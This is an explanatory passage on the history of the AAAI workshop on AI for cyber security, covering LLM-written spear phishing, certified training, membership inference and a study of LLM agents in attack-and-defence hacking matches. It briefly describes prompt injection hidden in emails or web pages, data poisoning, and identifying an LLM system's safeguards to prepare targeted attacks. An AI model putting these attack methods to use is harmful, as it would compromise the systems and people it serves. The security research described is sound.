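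Phishing reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). The increase is consistent with the organisers' argument, but it doesn't show that better hardware and cryptography caused it, and some of it may reflect a greater willingness to report. The same study tested AI as a defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, detected 97.25% of 363 phishing emails with no false alarms. It missed about ten, and an attacker may need only one to succeed.

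The organisers planned a one-day meeting for about 50 people, with two invited talks, 15- to 20-minute paper presentations and a panel on practical issues. It is unclear how closely the day followed this plan or who spoke. The AICS entry in Bajaj, Kumar and colleagues' report on that year's workshops only repeats the text of the call.

### How strong was the claim of low adoption?

In 2023, the organisers repeated their claim about adoption but narrowed it slightly, to "many real world cyber security situations". They still gave practical constraints and poor explanations as reasons, and added the lack of formal guarantees, meaning mathematical proof that a system will behave as intended under realistic conditions. They no longer listed certification, known vulnerabilities or analysts' distrust as separate reasons, though they asked for explanations to be "trustworthy".

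The organisers did not cite a survey or give a figure in either year. Their claim still deserves some weight, because several of them worked for the US government or its research laboratories and were well placed to see which tools security teams used. But it can't have applied to every task, since spam filters were already making routine decisions without human help. Both calls also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the claim is poor evidence of how widely security teams use AI today.

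## How did the workshop take up large language models from 2024 on?

The AICS organisers made large language models (LLMs) part of the workshop's emphasis in 2024, in the first call for papers they wrote after the release of ChatGPT. LLMs are AI models that learn from very large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce code. In 2025 the organisers turned to protecting AI systems themselves. By 2026, when the workshop met in Singapore, researchers were presenting agents, which are LLM-based systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line.

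### 2024: generative AI as a tool and a target

AAAI held its 2024 workshops in Vancouver on 26 and 27 February. In the call on AAAI's website, the organisers put the emphasis on using generative AI, "including LLMs", for security problems, and on adversarial attacks against such models. Generative AI produces new text, images or code, whereas most systems at earlier editions sorted existing files or messages into classes. The organisers also added foundation models, large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own tasks, at the end of a list of 18 topics. Most of the other topics were familiar, such as anomaly detection, game theory and explanations of security decisions.

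Ankit Shah gave more of the reasoning in *The AAAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS)*, an emailed version of the call. The organisers repeated their 2023 argument about phishing and misinformation, and added that LLMs made some of these attacks easier to construct. Attackers used to have to choose between sending everybody the same message and putting more effort into well-researched messages for a few people. An LLM can write a different message for each target with little effort, which may let attackers reach many people with a high success rate. The organisers gave no figures for how often this was happening.

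They still maintained that security teams made little use of AI because of limited power and memory, a lack of formal guarantees and poor explanations. LLMs don't obviously help with any of these. They need far more memory and computing power than a typical malware classifier, and their behavior is harder to prove anything about. An LLM can generate a fluent English explanation of its verdict, but the explanation may not match how it reached the verdict.

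All seven organisers of the 2023 edition stayed on, and Shah, then at the University of South Florida, joined them. They considered only full papers of six to eight pages and set a later deadline for what they called "unloved papers" from the main AAAI conference. They planned two invited talks and a panel on practical issues, but it is uncertain who spoke or which papers the workshop accepted.

### 2025: AI as the thing to defend

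The next edition, held in Philadelphia during AAAI's workshop days of 3 and 4 March 2025, emphasised the "Security of AI-enabled Systems". In the call (AAAI, 2024), the organisers wrote that AI had shown great promise in helping people make security decisions and "even automating critical security functions", but that the AI systems were themselves vulnerable. They no longer complained that few people used AI in security, and their focus had moved from the founders' interest in defending networks with AI to protecting the AI itself.

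The two questions are closely related, because an AI system that guards a network also gives attackers a way into it. If a company lets an AI system read security alerts and disconnect infected machines, an attacker who can mislead the system can hide a break-in or make it disconnect a healthy server. If the system only ranks alerts for an analyst, the attacker still has to get past the analyst. The danger grows with the system's authority, which is one reason to prefer decision support over full automation, as the 2016 panel did.

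The organisers named three kinds of threat:

- Adversarial attacks can take a new form with an LLM. An attacker may hide text that the model treats as an instruction in an ordinary-looking email or web page.
- Data breaches expose information that the system learned from or handles, such as customer records.
- Model manipulation changes the model itself, for example by data poisoning.

AICS had already made attacks on machine learning its theme in 2019, but that call was about attacks on what a model learns and how it classifies things. The 2025 theme covered the whole system around the model. The organisers also added ethics, privacy and governance to the topics, and cut the list from 18 topics to five broad ones. LLMs did not appear by name, and generative AI appeared only in a note on what the organisers meant by "AI".

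Staheli had left, and the other seven organisers stayed. Alon, Annunziata and colleagues repeat the call in the past tense in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference* and note that the AICS organisers filed no formal report. The speakers, papers and attendance are therefore uncertain, as they are for 2024.

### 2026: Singapore

The 2026 edition took place on 26 January in Singapore and was the first to meet in person outside the United States and Canada. Its co-chairs were Wai Tuck Wong, Raff, Ridley, Ross, Shah, Sinha, Wollaber and Sagar Samtani. Holt had left, and Sinha was still the only founder among them. Wong wrote the account of the workshop in Abbasi-Asl, Ali and colleagues' *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2026 AAAI Conference*.

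The official emphasis of the 2026 workshop is unclear, because its call for papers does not seem to be online. An event listing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security 2026*, gives the focus as human-machine teaming. That was the theme in 2020, so the Laboratory may have reused an old description. Wong doesn't mention teaming as a theme, and describes a field that had expanded towards both more rigorous assurance of AI systems and the use of LLMs in everyday security work. The day began with the more theoretical papers and moved on to LLMs and agents. Wong describes six papers, four of them about LLMs.

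### Guarantees and privacy

Sun Jun of Singapore Management University gave a keynote called "Towards Guaranteed AI Safety". Sun argued that progress depends on turning broad security goals into precise, checkable properties. For example, the goal "The assistant must not leak customer data" might become the property that the assistant never sends a customer's record to anyone who lacks permission to see it. This property might assume that an attacker can write emails to the assistant but can't change the list of permissions. An assumption about what the attacker can do is called a threat model, and without one, nobody can tell whether a successful attack breaks the guarantee or falls outside it.

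Sun wanted guarantees that people could prove, measure or enforce in working systems, and the talk was about how to supply them. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, a measurement gives a failure rate for the cases tested, and enforcement might mean a separate program that checks each message before it goes out. In both 2023 and 2024, the organisers had listed the lack of formal guarantees as an obstacle to adoption.

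One of the more theoretical papers dealt with membership inference, the task of working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can be a serious breach of privacy even if the model never reveals the record. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease. The researchers examined trained models with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. An organisation can use such a test to check its own model for leaks, but an attacker may also be able to use it.

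### What certified training guarantees

Another paper used certified training to make neural networks more robust. This technique addresses a weakness of adversarial training, which Li's team used in the 2019 malware challenge. The tampered examples used in adversarial training may not be the worst possible, and Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang noted in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) that later, stronger attacks had often defeated such defences.

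Certified training replaces the search for bad cases with a calculation that covers all of them. For any input,

error under the best attack found ≤ error under the worst permitted attack ≤ certified bound.

Adversarial training lowers the quantity on the left, which may be well below the true worst case in the middle. Certified training lowers the quantity on the right, and this forces the worst case down too. It works roughly as follows:

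1. The designer defines the permitted changes. For an image, the rule might be that an attacker can change the brightness of each pixel by at most ε.
2. A program calculates a limit on how far these changes could move the network's output. Finding the exact worst case usually takes too long, so the program solves an easier problem whose answer is never below it.
3. During training, the program adjusts the network to lower this limit as well as the ordinary error. To do so, it works out how a small adjustment to each part of the network would affect the limit.
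4. After training, the program checks each test image. The network gives every class a score and picks the highest. If no permitted change could push another class above the correct one, the program issues a certificate for that image.

The limit often overestimates the worst case. Suppose a pixel's brightness can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, two units in the network both copy it, and a third unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a simple program that tracks only the range of each unit will calculate a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can build up over many layers. Raghunathan and colleagues used a more elaborate calculation, but it could also overestimate the worst case.

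They tested their method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a small network with one hidden layer. They proved that no attack could cause more than 35% error on the test images if it changed each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This is an early result on an easy task, but it shows how a certificate can limit the error from every attack of a given size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

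The promise has several limits:

- It covers only the permitted changes. An attacker who changes one pixel by 0.2 is outside it.
- It applies to particular images. The 65% figure is a good guide to new images only if they resemble the test images.
- For a new image whose true class nobody knows, a certificate shows that small changes won't alter the network's answer. The answer may still be wrong.
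- An image without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the calculation may have been too pessimistic.
- A certificate against altered inputs gives no protection from poisoned training data or privacy leaks.

Because of the first limit, the AICS paper dealt with "convolutional perturbations", which replace each pixel with a weighted mix of itself and its neighbours, as blurring and sharpening do. Blur is common in real photographs, but even a slight blur can change the pixels along an edge by much more than 0.1, so a certificate for small changes to individual pixels doesn't cover it.

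Certifying a malware detector is even harder, because a limit on the size of each change doesn't cover the added bytes that can mislead a detector like MalConv. A useful certificate would have to account for those bytes.

### LLMs in working security tools

The other keynote speaker was Eugene Lim of Open Government Products, a team in Singapore's Government Technology Agency. Lim described how practitioners had already built LLMs into their everyday security tools. According to Wong, Lim saw the most value in finding vulnerabilities faster, making analysts more productive and uncovering business-logic bugs.

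A business-logic bug is a flaw in the rules of an application. For example, an online shop might let a customer use the same discount code twice, or see someone else's invoice by changing a number in the web address. Each line of code does what the programmer intended, so a scanner that looks for known dangerous patterns finds nothing. A reviewer has to understand what the shop is for and what customers should be able to do to spot the flaw. LLMs can read the code together with its documentation, which may be why they help with bugs that were previously hard to find.

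Lim's talk is evidence against the organisers' earlier claim that AI had made little progress in real security work, at least for LLMs. But it is one practitioner's account, and Wong gives no figures for how many flaws the tools found or how many of their warnings were false.

One LLM paper tested how well LLM-based tools help ordinary users collect data from websites, a task that can be useful in security research. Another showed that outsiders may be able to identify which safeguards an LLM system uses, which could help them prepare more targeted attacks.

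The last two papers were about Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source framework for building security agents. One introduced it, and the other tested how agents built with it performed against each other.

### Agents against agents

The second CAI paper, *Cybersecurity AI*, addressed an old question at AICS, whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 capture-the-flag matches on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for security training. Players in these matches score by finding secret pieces of text, or "flags", on a computer.

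In most such contests, known as "Jeopardy-style", players solve separate puzzles without a live opponent. In these matches, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines, and each had 15 minutes to defend its own machine while attacking the other. Each team had two agents working at the same time, one attacking and one defending. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, an LLM from May 2025. A team could earn up to 300 points for flags and up to 200 for keeping its services available, so a defender who shut everything down to keep intruders out would lose points.

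With two teams in each match, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence:

| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: gained access to the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: fixed at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: fixed one and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

On the loosest definition of success, defence did better, at 54.3% against 28.3%. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the advantage disappeared under the stricter definitions. Fourteen of the 25 teams that fixed a vulnerability lost some availability during the match, in some cases because the agent broke something unrelated. Such losses would matter in practice, since a hospital or a bank can't accept a defence that keeps taking its systems offline.

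Twelve matches were draws, most often because neither team captured a flag and both kept their services running. Only three of the 11 wins came from capturing flags, and the other eight were decided by service availability. Only one team took full control of its opponent's machine.

Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between attack and the stricter kinds of defence, but with so few matches they could easily have missed one. By their method for calculating margins of error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 43% for gaining access, and from 8% to 28% for complete defence. These ranges are compatible with equal rates and also with a large advantage for attackers. The paper therefore overstates its results when it presents them as the first controlled evidence against the view that AI favours attackers.

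Their statistical test also treats all the results as independent, which they describe as cautious, but that holds only if attack and defence tend to succeed on the same machines. The two teams in a match shared a machine type and affected each other's results, so 46 attempts provide less information than 46 separate matches would.

The comparison between the two roles is also unequal. The defending agent started with full control of its machine, while the attacking agent had only a network address. This is realistic, but fixing a flaw and breaking in are different tasks, and a defender who fixes one flaw may leave others open. The most useful finding is probably that the result depends on what counts as a successful defence.

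The success rates are already out of date because LLMs have improved a great deal since May 2025. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches also work for Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI, and the paper's summary ends with a call for defenders to adopt open-source frameworks like CAI. Both sides used CAI in every match, so it gave neither an advantage, but the results don't show that CAI is better than other tools.

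In a second paper with the same main title, *Cybersecurity AI*, the company's researchers reported that CAI had come first at several hacking competitions in 2025 (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025). In one contest with 163 teams, it captured 19 of the 20 flags. They concluded that good agents had effectively solved Jeopardy-style contests, and that organisers should switch to attack-and-defence formats, which test whether a player can adapt to an opponent. They called this ability "uniquely human, for now", but the 23 matches can't support that claim because no humans played in them.

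### Will there be a 2027 edition?

It is not known whether AICS will be part of AAAI-27, whose workshops are in Montréal on 22 and 23 February 2027, or what its emphasis would be. AAAI (2026) set a deadline of 28 August 2026 for workshop proposals and planned to decide on them by 25 September. Authors were due to hear about their papers by 2 December, so if AAAI accepted AICS, the organisers have probably chosen the papers by now.

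Two of AAAI's rules could affect the workshop. AAAI discourages teams of more than five organisers unless they have a strong reason, and AICS had eight in 2026. AAAI may also suggest that workshops on overlapping subjects merge. Organisers can refuse, but AAAI may then have room for only one of the workshops.
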